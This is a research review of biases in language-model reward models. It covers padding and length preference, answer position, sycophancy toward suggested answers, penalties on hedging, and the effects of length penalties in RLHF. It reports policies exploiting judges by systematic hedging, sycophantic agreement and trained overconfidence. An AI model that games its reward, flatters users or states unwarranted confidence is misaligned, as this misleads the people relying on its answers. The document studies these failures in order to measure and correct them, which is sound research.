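The newer models make the opposite mistake from DeBERTa. Their developers selected training data to remove the preference for long answers. Skywork, for example, chose 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. Fein and colleagues find that this can overcorrect. A reader may prefer a short correct solution to a padded one, but a padded correct solution should still beat a wrong one. Padding reversed the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's preference on a net 14 of every 100 questions. The AllenAI model did little better than chance on padded solutions.

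Yet the same AllenAI model favours richer answers on another test. *SteerRM* reports that it is right 90.7% of the time on RM-Bench when the correct answer has the richer style and 43.8% when the incorrect one does. RM-Bench started with detailed answers and used a language model to write plainer versions, whereas the long GSM8K solutions are short ones that a language model padded. A reward model may well score detail and Markdown highly but penalise padding. It would then have no single "length preference" to measure, and a direction found with padded maths solutions would capture only part of how it treats long answers.

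On the varied answers of RewardBench 2, all four newer models' rewards still rise with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Removing the length direction raised these correlations slightly, as expected if the direction carried a penalty on length. The correlations pool answers to different prompts, and some prompts call for longer answers. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the newer models' correlations were between −0.06 and 0.13 on general requests and between −0.02 and 0.03 on maths. These are far below the 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT in 2023, though the answers and prompts were different.

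The projection does little harm to accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a maths problem, the projection changed the newer models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points and raised DeBERTa's from 32.8% to 36.4%. Cruder corrections do more harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that in Bu and colleagues' experiments, balancing the data for length or giving length its own head more than doubled the failure rate on pairs where annotators had chosen the longer answer.

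### Biases that resist the projection

Fein and colleagues divide reward-model biases into two classes. Low-complexity biases, which the projection reduces, include length, lower scores for hedging phrases, and a preference for answers in a particular position. High-complexity biases, which it does not fix, include sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models.

The method can work well on answer position. In a multiple-choice question, accuracy should not depend on whether the correct answer is listed under A or D. DeBERTa's accuracy on maths questions varied across the four positions with a standard deviation of 27.7 points, and removing the position directions cut this to 4.3. Even within this class, the method does not always work. The same treatment left the standard deviation for Skywork's Llama model almost unchanged, at 7.7 points compared with 7.6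 before, and in the GSM8K test the projection did not significantly change how that model treated padded solutions.

The sycophancy test included a suggested answer in the user's message. On one set of general reasoning questions, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to a wrong suggestion 36.5% of the time when it would otherwise have been right, and accepted a correct suggestion 57.0% of the time when it would otherwise have been wrong. Deleting the direction for agreement lowered these rates to 16.0% and 16.8%. The model seems to use the same direction whether the user is right or wrong, so removing it also discards useful information.

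Reward models' bias toward particular writing styles is subtler. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of one language model compared with a panel of nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but it was 0.37 for the smallest Skywork model's scores and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They argue that this bias is too entangled with content to remove with a simple projection, but they don't report trying one.

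They offer a second kind of evidence for the two classes. For each bias, they trained a linear classifier on the final hidden state to separate two groups of answers, removed the direction it found, and trained another classifier. The scores below are AUCs, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges are across the five reward models.

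| Groups to separate | First classifier | After deleting one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Padded and short solutions | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Answer positions | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Writing styles | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong and with right suggestions | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

The table supports the division less well than Fein and colleagues suggest. Writing style falls to near chance after one deletion in four of the five models, much as position does, and the first classifier separates the two about equally well. The largest residue, 0.77, is for length in the smallest Skywork model. The division therefore rests mainly on whether the projection helps in practice, which is how Fein and colleagues define it.

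### Why easy removal does not show cheap learning

At a reward model's last layer, the score is w·h, so only the part of h along w affects it. Deleting that direction would make every answer score the same, removing the effect of quality as well as length. If deleting the direction of a probe built from the short correct and incorrect solutions in Fein's data reduced the newer models to guessing, that would show that quality can also be removed in one step, but not that quality was easy to learn. Fein and colleagues don't report this control.

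Extractability is a property of the network before preference training, whereas these hidden states come from finished reward models. Training may have gathered scattered information about length into one direction, or that direction may already have existed.

Results from the finished models also suggest that a network does not necessarily rely most on the features it represents most clearly. DeBERTa relied on length far more than the other models, yet the classifier was worst at separating padded from short solutions in DeBERTa (0.84, against at least 0.996 in the newer models). A reward model must detect padding to penalise it, so training it to stop rewarding length may make it represent length more clearly. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found something similar in models that judge how sentences relate. It used description length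 to measure two biases, towards overlapping words and towards negation.

For formatting, there is better evidence about the network before preference training. *SteerRM* uses sparse autoencoders fitted to the base Llama 3.1 8B model, before any preference training. These break a hidden state into many features, only a few of them active at once. One feature in layer 3 responds to the markers for bold text. The researchers picked the ten features that responded most reliably to Markdown and set them to zero in six reward models that had started from this Llama model or its chat version. Accuracy on pairs where the wrong answer had the richer style rose by 7.3 points on average. Features picked in one reward model also reduced the bias in the five others, though with larger losses elsewhere. All six models therefore had a representation of formatting available from the start.

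This supports half of the extractability view, that surface features are ready for use before preference training. The method can't test the other half, that quality is less ready. The autoencoders described the reward models' hidden states well only in layers 0 to 9, so the search for formatting features stopped there. If later layers represent quality, a similar search would have missed it. Not searching the later layers also weakens the finding that formatting features sit mainly in layers 1 to 3.

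One experiment in *SteerRM* seems to contradict Fein and colleagues. Subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain answers from the hidden states lowered overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5% in all six models, including the AllenAI model that Fein and colleagues had repaired by removing one direction. *SteerRM* concludes that formatting and quality are too entangled to separate without sparse features. But it subtracted the same vector from every answer, whether or not the answer contained Markdown, and did so at several layers. Fein and colleagues removed only as much of the direction as each answer contained, and only at the last layer. Subtracting a fixed vector there, before a linear head, would lower every score by the same amount and change no comparison, so the damage in *SteerRM* must have come from later layers processing states that no real text produces.

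### Larger models and the length signal

Rafailov and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that model size matters. They used DPO to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, at seven values of β. They sampled summaries from each trained policy and fitted a straight line predicting log[π(answer)/π₀(answer)], which is DPO's implicit reward divided by β, from the number of tokens. Length explained a clearly larger share of the variation (R²) for the smallest model than for the other two, and a larger share at every size when the KL budget was tight. They suggest that limited capacity explains both patterns.

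The result for the KL budget fits the two-feature model, in which length dominates while the weights are still close to where they started. The result for size is harder to interpret, because the measure itself can produce a link with length. The tokens a policy samples are, on average, more likely under the policy than under the starting model. Each token therefore adds, on average, a positive amount to log[π/π₀], equal to the KL divergence at that step. Longer answers thus tend to have a larger total even if training taught the policy nothing about length.

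This matters more the further the policy has moved from its starting point. Suppose answers average 38 tokens with a standard deviation of 14, about what the Reddit summaries show, and the changes per token are small and independent. If each token adds 0.1 on average, length explains about 20% of the variation. If each adds 0.4, it explains about 50%. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further than the others did at the same β, so some of its higher R² could be an artefact. The same effect probably accounts for part of the contrast that Park and colleagues drew between answers in the preference data and answers the policy wrote. It does not explain the finding about the KL budget, because the artefact should shrink under a tight budget and Rafailov and colleagues found the reverse.

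Their result also seems to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that deeper networks rely more on shortcuts, but the two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Hermann and colleagues set each feature's availability by hand, so extra layers could add only the bias that comes from nonlinear processing. A larger pretrained language model has also learned more from its training text, and may represent quality more clearly. The two larger Pythia models differ in size but not in depth, since both have 32 layers. The measures differ too. Hermann and colleagues measured reliance beyond what an optimal classifier would show, while R² measures length's share of all the variation and falls whenever a model responds to more things besides length. Depth could make a network rely more on the easier feature while better pretraining narrows the difference in ease between length and quality.

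*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) suggests that making a reward model larger does not help by itself, though it did not use pretrained language models. A larger reward network came closer than a smaller one to the true reward on the situations it had trained on, but was much further from it on the situations that arose during reinforcement learning.

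The cleanest comparison for reward models comes from Wang, Donoway and Murfet, who trained Gemma 2 chat models of three sizes on the same 74,508 preference pairs. The entries are accuracies on RM-Bench, averaged over five runs.

| Size (parameters) | Correct answer has richer style | Styles match | Incorrect answer has richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 85.8% | 67.2% | 41.5% |
| 9 billion | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
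| 27 billion | 87.7% | 71.2% | 44.3% |

The largest model judges content somewhat better than the smallest, by 4 points when the styles match and by 8 on RewardBench 2. But the gap between the first and last columns stays at about 44 points at every model size. Under the quality-concept view, the bias should have faded as networks improved, but it did not over this range. The results are closer to the rater-preference view, under which size should make little difference once a network can fit the labels.

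The source of the bias also seems to be the same at each size. Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted the training pairs to reduce the bias in the 9-billion model. The same pair weights, without recalculation, raised accuracy in the last column by 16.0 points for the 2-billion model and 13.6 for the 27-billion one. The gain was only 2.8 points for an 8-billion Llama model, so which pairs cause the bias may depend more on model family than on size.

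Comparing Skywork's two Qwen models, which share a training recipe and differ about thirteenfold in size, does not clearly show whether reliance on length changes with size. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between reward and length is 0.47 for the smaller model and 0.30 for the larger. Among answers to the same general request, the figures are 0.09 and 0.07, and in the GSM8K test the two models lost similar amounts to padding, 12 and 14 points. The best evidence for any decline with size is the step from 1 billion to 2.8 billion parameters in Pythia, which is well below the size of most current chatbots.

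### Measuring what quality costs

Cruz and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, but none of the features whose description lengths they measured concerned the quality of an answer. They lacked the hardware to compute these figures for the large version of GPT-2 they also trained, so they had results only for the small one and could not say whether the gap changes with size. The figures also varied with the set-up. For example, counting spaces had a relative description length of 0.19 in the sentiment experiments and 0.29 in a parallel set on toxicity.

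A direct test would apply the method of Voita and Titov to a pretrained network before any preference training, and measure how many bits a probe needs to tell which of two answers is longer, and how many to tell which is better. Raters' choices would be the wrong labels for quality, because their noise alone would make quality look more complex. If a rater picks the better answer 80% of the time, encoding 1,000 labels takes at least 722 bits even for a probe that recognises quality perfectly, while encoding length labels can take almost none. Fein's maths solutions avoid this problem because the answers are checkable, and the short correct and incorrect versions have similar lengths. They would measure correctness in arithmetic, which is only part of what raters mean by quality.

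*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) proposes a broader measure, which scores how well a whole representation suits a task without requiring researchers to specify in advance which features are spurious. It could show whether a larger network's representation is better suited to predicting raters' choices, but not whether those predictions would rely on length or quality.

The three Gemma models would be a good place to start. Style influences all three about equally, so if extractability determines that influence, formatting and length should be easier to extract than correctness by about the same ratio at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. If correctness gets much easier to extract as the models grow, the cause of style's influence is more likely to be in the preference pairs that all three share.

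## Do reward models penalise hedging and reward a confident tone?

Reward models mostly mark down hedged answers, whether the claim being hedged is well established or false. There is less evidence that they reward emphatic wording for its own sake. A good reward model can mostly ignore length and formatting and judge the content, but it can't ignore hedging, because a hedge indicates how far to trust the answer. The words "I'm not entirely sure" are too cautious before "exercise lowers blood pressure", which is well established, but they are a useful warning before a false claim.

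### What a hedge should be worth

According to Fein and colleagues, a reward model that can judge the question should rank correct answers first, then correct answers with a hedge, then wrong answers with a hedge, and finally wrong answers without one. If being correct is worth 4 points, and a hedge lowers a correct answer's score by 1 point and raises a wrong answer's score by 1 point, the results are the scores in the second column of the table. The other two columns of scores add a flat penalty for every hedge, whether or not the answer is right.

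| Answer | No flat penalty | 2-point penalty | 5-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Correct, hedged | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Wrong, hedged | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a flat penalty for hedging of more than 1 point, the blunt wrong answer scores higher than the hedged wrong one. Above 3 points, it also scores higher than the hedged correct one, which is a much worse mistake.

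### Hedged answers in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested both comparisons on the five reward models from their length experiments, using four sets of questions with checkable answers. The plain version was "The answer is X", and the hedged version was "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

Overall, every model preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. On school maths, the four newer models chose the hedged version at most 5.6% of the time. Only one of the 20 combinations of model and question set went the other way. The AllenAI model chose the hedged version 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. (The paper's main text gives "22.6%", but its appendix shows that the unit is points.) Skywork's Llama model preferred a hedged correct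 answer to a blunt wrong one on only 26.5% of the maths questions.

The researchers then deleted the direction that separates hedged from plain answers, as they had done for length. The table's first column of results averages all four question sets, and the others use only MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The last two columns compare plain and hedged versions of the correct answer, split by whether the model had ranked that answer above the wrong one when neither was hedged.

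| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Prefers hedged wrong answer to blunt wrong one | Prefers plain correct answer, having ranked it right | Prefers plain correct answer, having ranked it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 9.4 → −3.6 | 37.6% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 58.3% | 48.6% → 39.2% |
| Skywork (Qwen3 0.6B) | 30.6 → −1.5 | 2.9% → 82.9% | 99.5% → 62.7% | 95.4% → 41.6% |
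| Skywork (Qwen3 8B) | 23.1 → 1.8 | 6.1% → 69.7% | 99.8% → 69.6% | 98.7% → 49.7% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 27.1 → 0.8 | 2.4% → 47.1% | 99.7% → 65.4% | 98.6% → 33.7% |
| AllenAI (Llama 3.1 8B) | 22.6 → 0.5 | 28.3% → 80.4% | 95.8% → 75.1% | 82.3% → 40.6% |

Before the change, the Skywork models preferred plain wording almost every time, even for answers they had ranked wrongly. Afterwards, all five models mostly preferred plain wording for answers they had ranked correctly and a hedge for those they had ranked wrongly. A large flat penalty on hedging seems to have hidden a smaller and more sensible response to it. The pattern is less clean on school maths, where Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model still preferred plain wording 60.8% of the time for answers it had ranked wrongly.

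Part of the pattern may come from how the test works. The score of the plain correct answer helps determine both whether the model ranked that answer correctly and whether plain wording outscored hedged wording. Anything that raises that score, even something unrelated to truth, makes both outcomes more likely.

The hedge also adds seven words, and the newer models penalise padding, so some of the loss may come from the extra words rather than the expressed doubt. Fein and colleagues did not test a confident opening of the same length.

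Deleting the hedging direction left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 unchanged at 70.1%, so the flat penalty was not improving accuracy there. But in one Skywork model, the average score gap between better and worse answers fell from 20.2 points to 5.2. If a developer keeps the same KL penalty coefficient β, this is roughly like multiplying β by four, so the repaired model would also push a policy much less hard.

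### Stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, expressed confidence as numbers instead of phrases. They took better and worse answers from RewardBench, added a prompt explaining a 0 to 10 confidence scale, and appended a high score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to each answer. They tested ArmoRM and the implicit reward of a DPO policy. Given two copies of the same answer, both consistently favoured the one with the higher score, whether it was a better or a worse answer.

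Raters can't have taught the models this preference directly, because preference datasets generally contain no such scores, as Leng and colleagues note. The models must have generalised from something else, perhaps a dislike of hedging phrases or an association between high numbers and good ratings. Fein and colleagues found that some reward models favour particular numbers on a scale, so they switched to the labels "low", "medium" and "high". They measured the correlation between the label each model favoured for the correct answer and whether the model had picked that answer. It ranged from zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork's Llama model.

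Deleting the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model. Removing only half of each component avoided this drop. The Llama model's preference for confidence therefore carried some information about which answers were right.

Leng and colleagues also trained policies. The table gives the calibration error of Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

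| Training | SciQ (science) | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 9.3 | 20.8 | 46.1 |
| Ordinary PPO | 6.8 | 17.3 | 42.5 |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 9.6 | 22.2 | 54.8 |
| The same, with a recalibrated reward model | 2.7 | 12.1 | 39.9 |
| PPO with a corrected reward calculation | 3.2 | 4.6 | 34.9 |

The paper states that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but in its own results for Llama, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 tests, probably because accuracy rose. Stated confidence does rise after RLHF, but the rise is justified when the policy is also right more often.

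The third row is better evidence of harm. When training prompts asked for a confidence score and the reward model favoured high ones, the error exceeded that of ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 tests. On several of them, the stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. That is what the amplification view predicts once the policy can reach a feature that the reward model likes. (Penalising length can also make a policy overconfident, as *Reward Bias Substitution* found.)

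Both repairs make the value of confidence depend on the answer. To recalibrate the reward model, Leng and colleagues fine-tuned it with the loss

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)),

so that confidence raises the score of a chosen answer and lowers that of a rejected one. The other repair leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, computes the reward, and adds 2 × (reward − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5). An answer 1 point above average gains 0.8 points for stating 90% confidence, and an answer 1 point below average loses 0.8. Neither method needs to know which answers are true. Both rely on the reward model or the raters to tell good answers from bad, so they can't correct an error that the raters missed.

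### Do raters dislike hedges?

A reward model could learn to penalise hedges because its raters dislike them, because its raters miss errors in confident text, or because it exaggerates either effect. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence on whether raters dislike hedges. They searched four preference datasets, including WebGPT's comparisons and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, for phrases that weaken a claim ("it could be") or strengthen it ("I'm certain"). Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. These raters had a slight preference against hedging and none for emphasis.

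Even the slight preference may be reasonable. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models to answer exam questions and express their certainty, 53% of answers with emphatic phrases were right, compared with 32% of hedged ones. Going only by these rates, a rater who wanted the correct answer should prefer the emphatic one about 60% of the time. In the preference data, hedged and unhedged texts also differ in content, so we can't tell from the counts whether raters disliked the hedge or the answer that came with it.

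In another of their experiments, participants saw only the opening words of an imaginary assistant's trivia answers and chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on emphatic answers 89% of the time, plain ones 86% and hedged ones 10%. A chatbot can therefore sound sure without emphatic phrases, just by leaving out hedges.

In a longer version with feedback, participants made the right choice 97% of the time when the assistant hedged only its wrong answers. When it gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 questions, they also did worse in the later rounds (86%), even though its hedges had become reliable again. Someone comparing a single pair of answers never experiences this later drop in accuracy, so even an honest preference label may not reflect it.

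Language models are likely to penalise hedging more than human labellers do. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, marked down answers containing phrases that expressed certainty or doubt, especially doubt.

### Do raters miss errors in confident text?

Raters who don't mind hedging can still favour confident answers if they miss the errors in them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had chatbots write answers under hidden instructions to sound either uncertain or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

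| Instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught fewer than one in ten of the errors in the authoritative answers and more than half of those in the cautious ones, although they were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style and knew the hypothesis, so their figures are uncertain. The difference between their 24.6% and 12.5% could be due to chance, but the gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is too large for that.

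A separate group rated quality, and their ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). This doesn't prove that tone raised the ratings, since better answers may also sound surer. The cautious instruction also increased refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and in an earlier experiment refusals lowered quality ratings more than any other kind of error, and much more than factual errors did.

Raters who miss errors cause a different problem for a reward model than raters who dislike hedges. Developers could tell raters not to mark hedges down, or remove the penalty on hedging afterwards. But when raters miss errors, some labels favour false answers, and a reward model that learned those labels perfectly would reward confident falsehoods. Removing the penalty on hedging would not correct the labels.

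### Does the reward model exaggerate?

Fein and colleagues collected no human judgements of their hedged pairs, so their results can't show that reward models penalise hedges more than raters do. Zhou and colleagues come closer to showing this, because they scored short replies about capital cities with the DeBERTa reward model and also examined its training datasets. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

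The 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged replies implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. In the training data, raters chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. If that means a split of about 54.5 to 45.5, it corresponds to a gap of 0.18 points. The comparison is imperfect because a hedge makes up much of a one-line reply and very little of a long one, but the mismatch is so large that the reward model seems likely to exaggerate raters' preference for plain replies.

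The emphatic replies provide part of the control that Fein's experiment lacked. They scored 3.2 points below the plain replies, which is more than half of the gap between plain and hedged replies. At least in this model, much of the apparent penalty for doubt may therefore be a penalty for talking about certainty at all. The lower score for emphatic replies is also the clearest evidence that reward models do not simply reward a confident tone.

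The penalty can also change with the training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model on pairs in which the chosen answers were longer and more hedged, and the correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. Length and hedging changed together in those pairs, so the model may have learned to prefer either one, but a reward model can evidently come to favour hedged answers when its training pairs do.

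### Why truth makes this harder for the extractability view

The DeBERTa scores fit the extractability view's prediction that a slight dislike among raters becomes a clear penalty in the reward model. But the view also requires that a better feature was available and that the model relied on the easier one instead, which is hard to establish for hedging.

A reward model can often distinguish a padded answer from a good one with little information about the subject. Judging a hedge, however, requires information about whether the answer is true. A network may represent this well for the capital of France and not at all for the capital of Mauritania, so the extractability of the quality concept varies by question. Where the information is missing, penalising hedges is a reasonable heuristic, because hedged answers are wrong more often and the model has no better feature to use.

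Hosking's results add a second difficulty. If raters overlook most factual errors in confident text, their choices depend less on truth than they should. A reward model might then give truth little weight, even if truth is easy to extract, because it barely affects the labels.

A network that represents both truth and hedging still has to combine them, because a hedge should lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. Learning this takes pairs in which a hedge wins on a wrong answer and pairs in which it loses on a right one, while learning a flat penalty on hedging takes far less evidence. Only about 5% of the texts that Zhou and colleagues examined contained a hedge, and raters who miss errors will mislabel some of the pairs that include one.

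Fein's projection is the best evidence that the newer models had the relevant knowledge but mostly failed to apply it to hedges, which gives some support to the extractability view. By contrast, on PlausibleQA, before any change to its hidden states, the AllenAI model preferred plain wording 84.6% of the time for answers it had ranked correctly and 23.5% for those it had ranked wrongly. Leng and colleagues' recalibrated reward model also came to prefer low confidence on worse answers, and could still tell better answers from worse ones. Both results suggest that preference training can connect tone to the quality concept when the data require it.

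Rewarding hedges would encourage too much hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to caption images, using a judge that compares the claims in its captions. A model can exploit such a judge by hedging systematically, so the method counts words such as "possibly" and "might" and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each one beyond a quota that grows with the caption's length. This limits the exploit but doesn't distinguish justified hedges from evasive ones.

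## What happens when length is removed from the reward?

Removing length from the reward usually shortens a chatbot's answers, but it has not reliably made reward models better at measuring quality. In one controlled experiment, it made the policy more confident and less accurate. Under the quality-concept view, the score should follow quality more closely once length is removed, whereas under the extractability view it should follow another surface feature instead.

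### Repairs to the reward model

ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts two linear heads on one network. The sum of their scores is trained to predict raters' choices, while an extra loss pushes one head's score to correlate with length and the other's not to. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the other. ODIN's best result in a comparison by Zhao and colleagues came from a Qwen policy that kept the best of eight answers. Its length-controlled win rate was 71.4%, against 68.3% with an ordinary reward model, and its answers were 22% shorter. This rate estimates how often the policy would win at equal length, using a regression on GPT-4's comparisons of each answer with a reference answer.

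Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add a penalty to the training loss. They sort answers into bins by length and measure how much the distribution of scores differs between each pair of bins. The penalty grows with these differences, so training favours a reward model whose scores have a similar distribution at every length. They note that a model can meet this condition without ignoring length. If the long answers in the data really are better on average, the penalty also pushes an accurate model to score them too low. A variant that applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers should reduce this problem.

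Wang and colleagues report that the method reduces four biases, including length bias and a tendency to agree with the user. But they tested each bias on a separate dataset built around it, so the results don't show whether suppressing one bias strengthens another.

Both methods use a simple description of how length affects the score, either a straight-line correlation or a set of bins. Zhao and colleagues instead let a small network learn the relationship. They first train an ordinary reward model, which has a length bias. The small network then learns to predict the reward from an answer's token count alone. Next, the reward model trains on the usual loss plus the size of the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two networks take turns training for eight steps each, so that the small one keeps tracking whatever dependence on length remains.

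The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the labels on Anthropic's dialogues, where the longer answer was chosen in 58% of pairs.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fitted curve | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
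| Gemma 2 9B, ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fitted curve | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy barely changes, because the gains on pairs where the shorter answer won roughly cancel the losses on the others. The average of the last two columns estimates accuracy on data where longer and shorter answers win equally often, and the fitted curve raises it by 0.9 points for Qwen and 3.5 for Gemma. These small gains give some support to the quality-concept view, since the repaired models must be using something besides length to achieve them. The policies improved more clearly. After DPO on the repaired model's labels, the Qwen policy wrote answers of 174 tokens instead of 254, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%.

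In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025, published at AAAI 2026), Kim, Oh and Lee changed the training data. They took 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer answer had won and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites kept the meaning but added or cut filler, and others kept the length but lost detail or accuracy. They counted a pair as length-biased if a reference reward model's preference reversed in more than half of the comparisons where only the length had changed, which was true of 47% of the pairs. For each biased pair, they cut the long answer to the length of the short one and trained the reward model to prefer the originally short one. They also trained it to prefer original answers to degraded versions of the same length.

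Repairing the reward model produced the largest improvement in a policy. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO on the repaired reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2% against Llama 2 7B's chat model, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained on the unrepaired one, and its answers were 45% shorter.

The repaired reward model itself looks much less impressive, averaging 50.6% on the original RewardBench, where guessing gets half the pairs right. On Arena votes that favoured a much shorter answer, its agreement with voters rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. The model no longer preferred longer answers, but it showed no apparent ability to judge quality on these tests. It may have learned to mark down filler, which would help a policy without improving benchmark scores much. It may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o-mini's rewriting, because the rewritten answer loses in both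 kinds of pair in Kim and colleagues' worked example.

Kim and colleagues also built their own version of ODIN on the same 3-billion-parameter model. The resulting policy's answers were about as short as those from the policy trained with paired rewrites, but its length-controlled win rate was 12.2%, lower than the unrepaired set-up's. Shorter answers therefore can't explain the gain from paired rewrites, and ODIN's benefit seems to depend on the model and the training method.

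### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

None of these comparisons tracked what happened to other surface features. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did so for a simple length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork's reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and changed the reward to

r(answer) − λ · (number of tokens)/100.

The experiment used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs of 600 steps at each value. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the strongest penalty.

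| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model answers factual questions in its own words, but not on MMLU, where it picks from a list of options. RLHF without the penalty left both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that hedges take up words, so a policy that must save tokens can drop them, and reward models already score hedged answers lower.

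That account explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Confidence rose by 4 points and accuracy fell by 15, so most of the harm came from wrong answers. The shorter answers may have left out facts or steps that lead a small model to the right answer, which would also explain why multiple-choice accuracy held steady. The fall in accuracy is unsurprising on the rater-preference view, since length was useful. It is harder to explain on the quality-concept view, which implies that accuracy should have risen.

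The size of the penalty also matters. Lamparth and colleagues set λ by hand and did not match it to the reward model's actual length bias. Fein and colleagues had found that this Skywork model's rewards hardly rose with length among answers to the same prompt. The penalty may therefore have created a bias against long answers when there was little bias toward them to remove, and a smaller penalty might have done less harm.

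They also measured whether the policy gave way when a user disagreed, and found no significant change. However, a separate analysis suggests that pressure for shorter answers could encourage flattery. They examined 14,375 answers from eight chatbots to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After controlling for the model and the post, answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

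### How removing length can raise confidence

In the GRPO experiment, the reward model's own preference for confident wording could not have changed, because the network stayed the same and only the penalty varied. Confidence can still rise, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose that the starting model's answers vary in length and confidence, and that each feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1. Their covariance is −0.4, so longer answers tend to be less confident, perhaps because they contain more caveats. The reward is 0.5 points per unit of length plus 0.3 per unit of confidence, and β is 1. With a single feature, the KL-penalised policy shifts the average by the slope times the variance, divided by β. With two, each feature also moves along with the other:

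- shift in confidence = (0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.4))/1 = 0.1
- shift in length = (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.4))/1 = 0.38

If a developer removes length from the reward, the shift in confidence triples to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the average length falls by 0.12.

| Reward | β | Shift in length | Shift in confidence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × length + 0.3 × confidence | 1 | +0.38 | +0.10 | 0.110 |
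| 0.3 × confidence | 1 | −0.12 | +0.30 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 × confidence | 0.64 | −0.19 | +0.47 | 0.110 |

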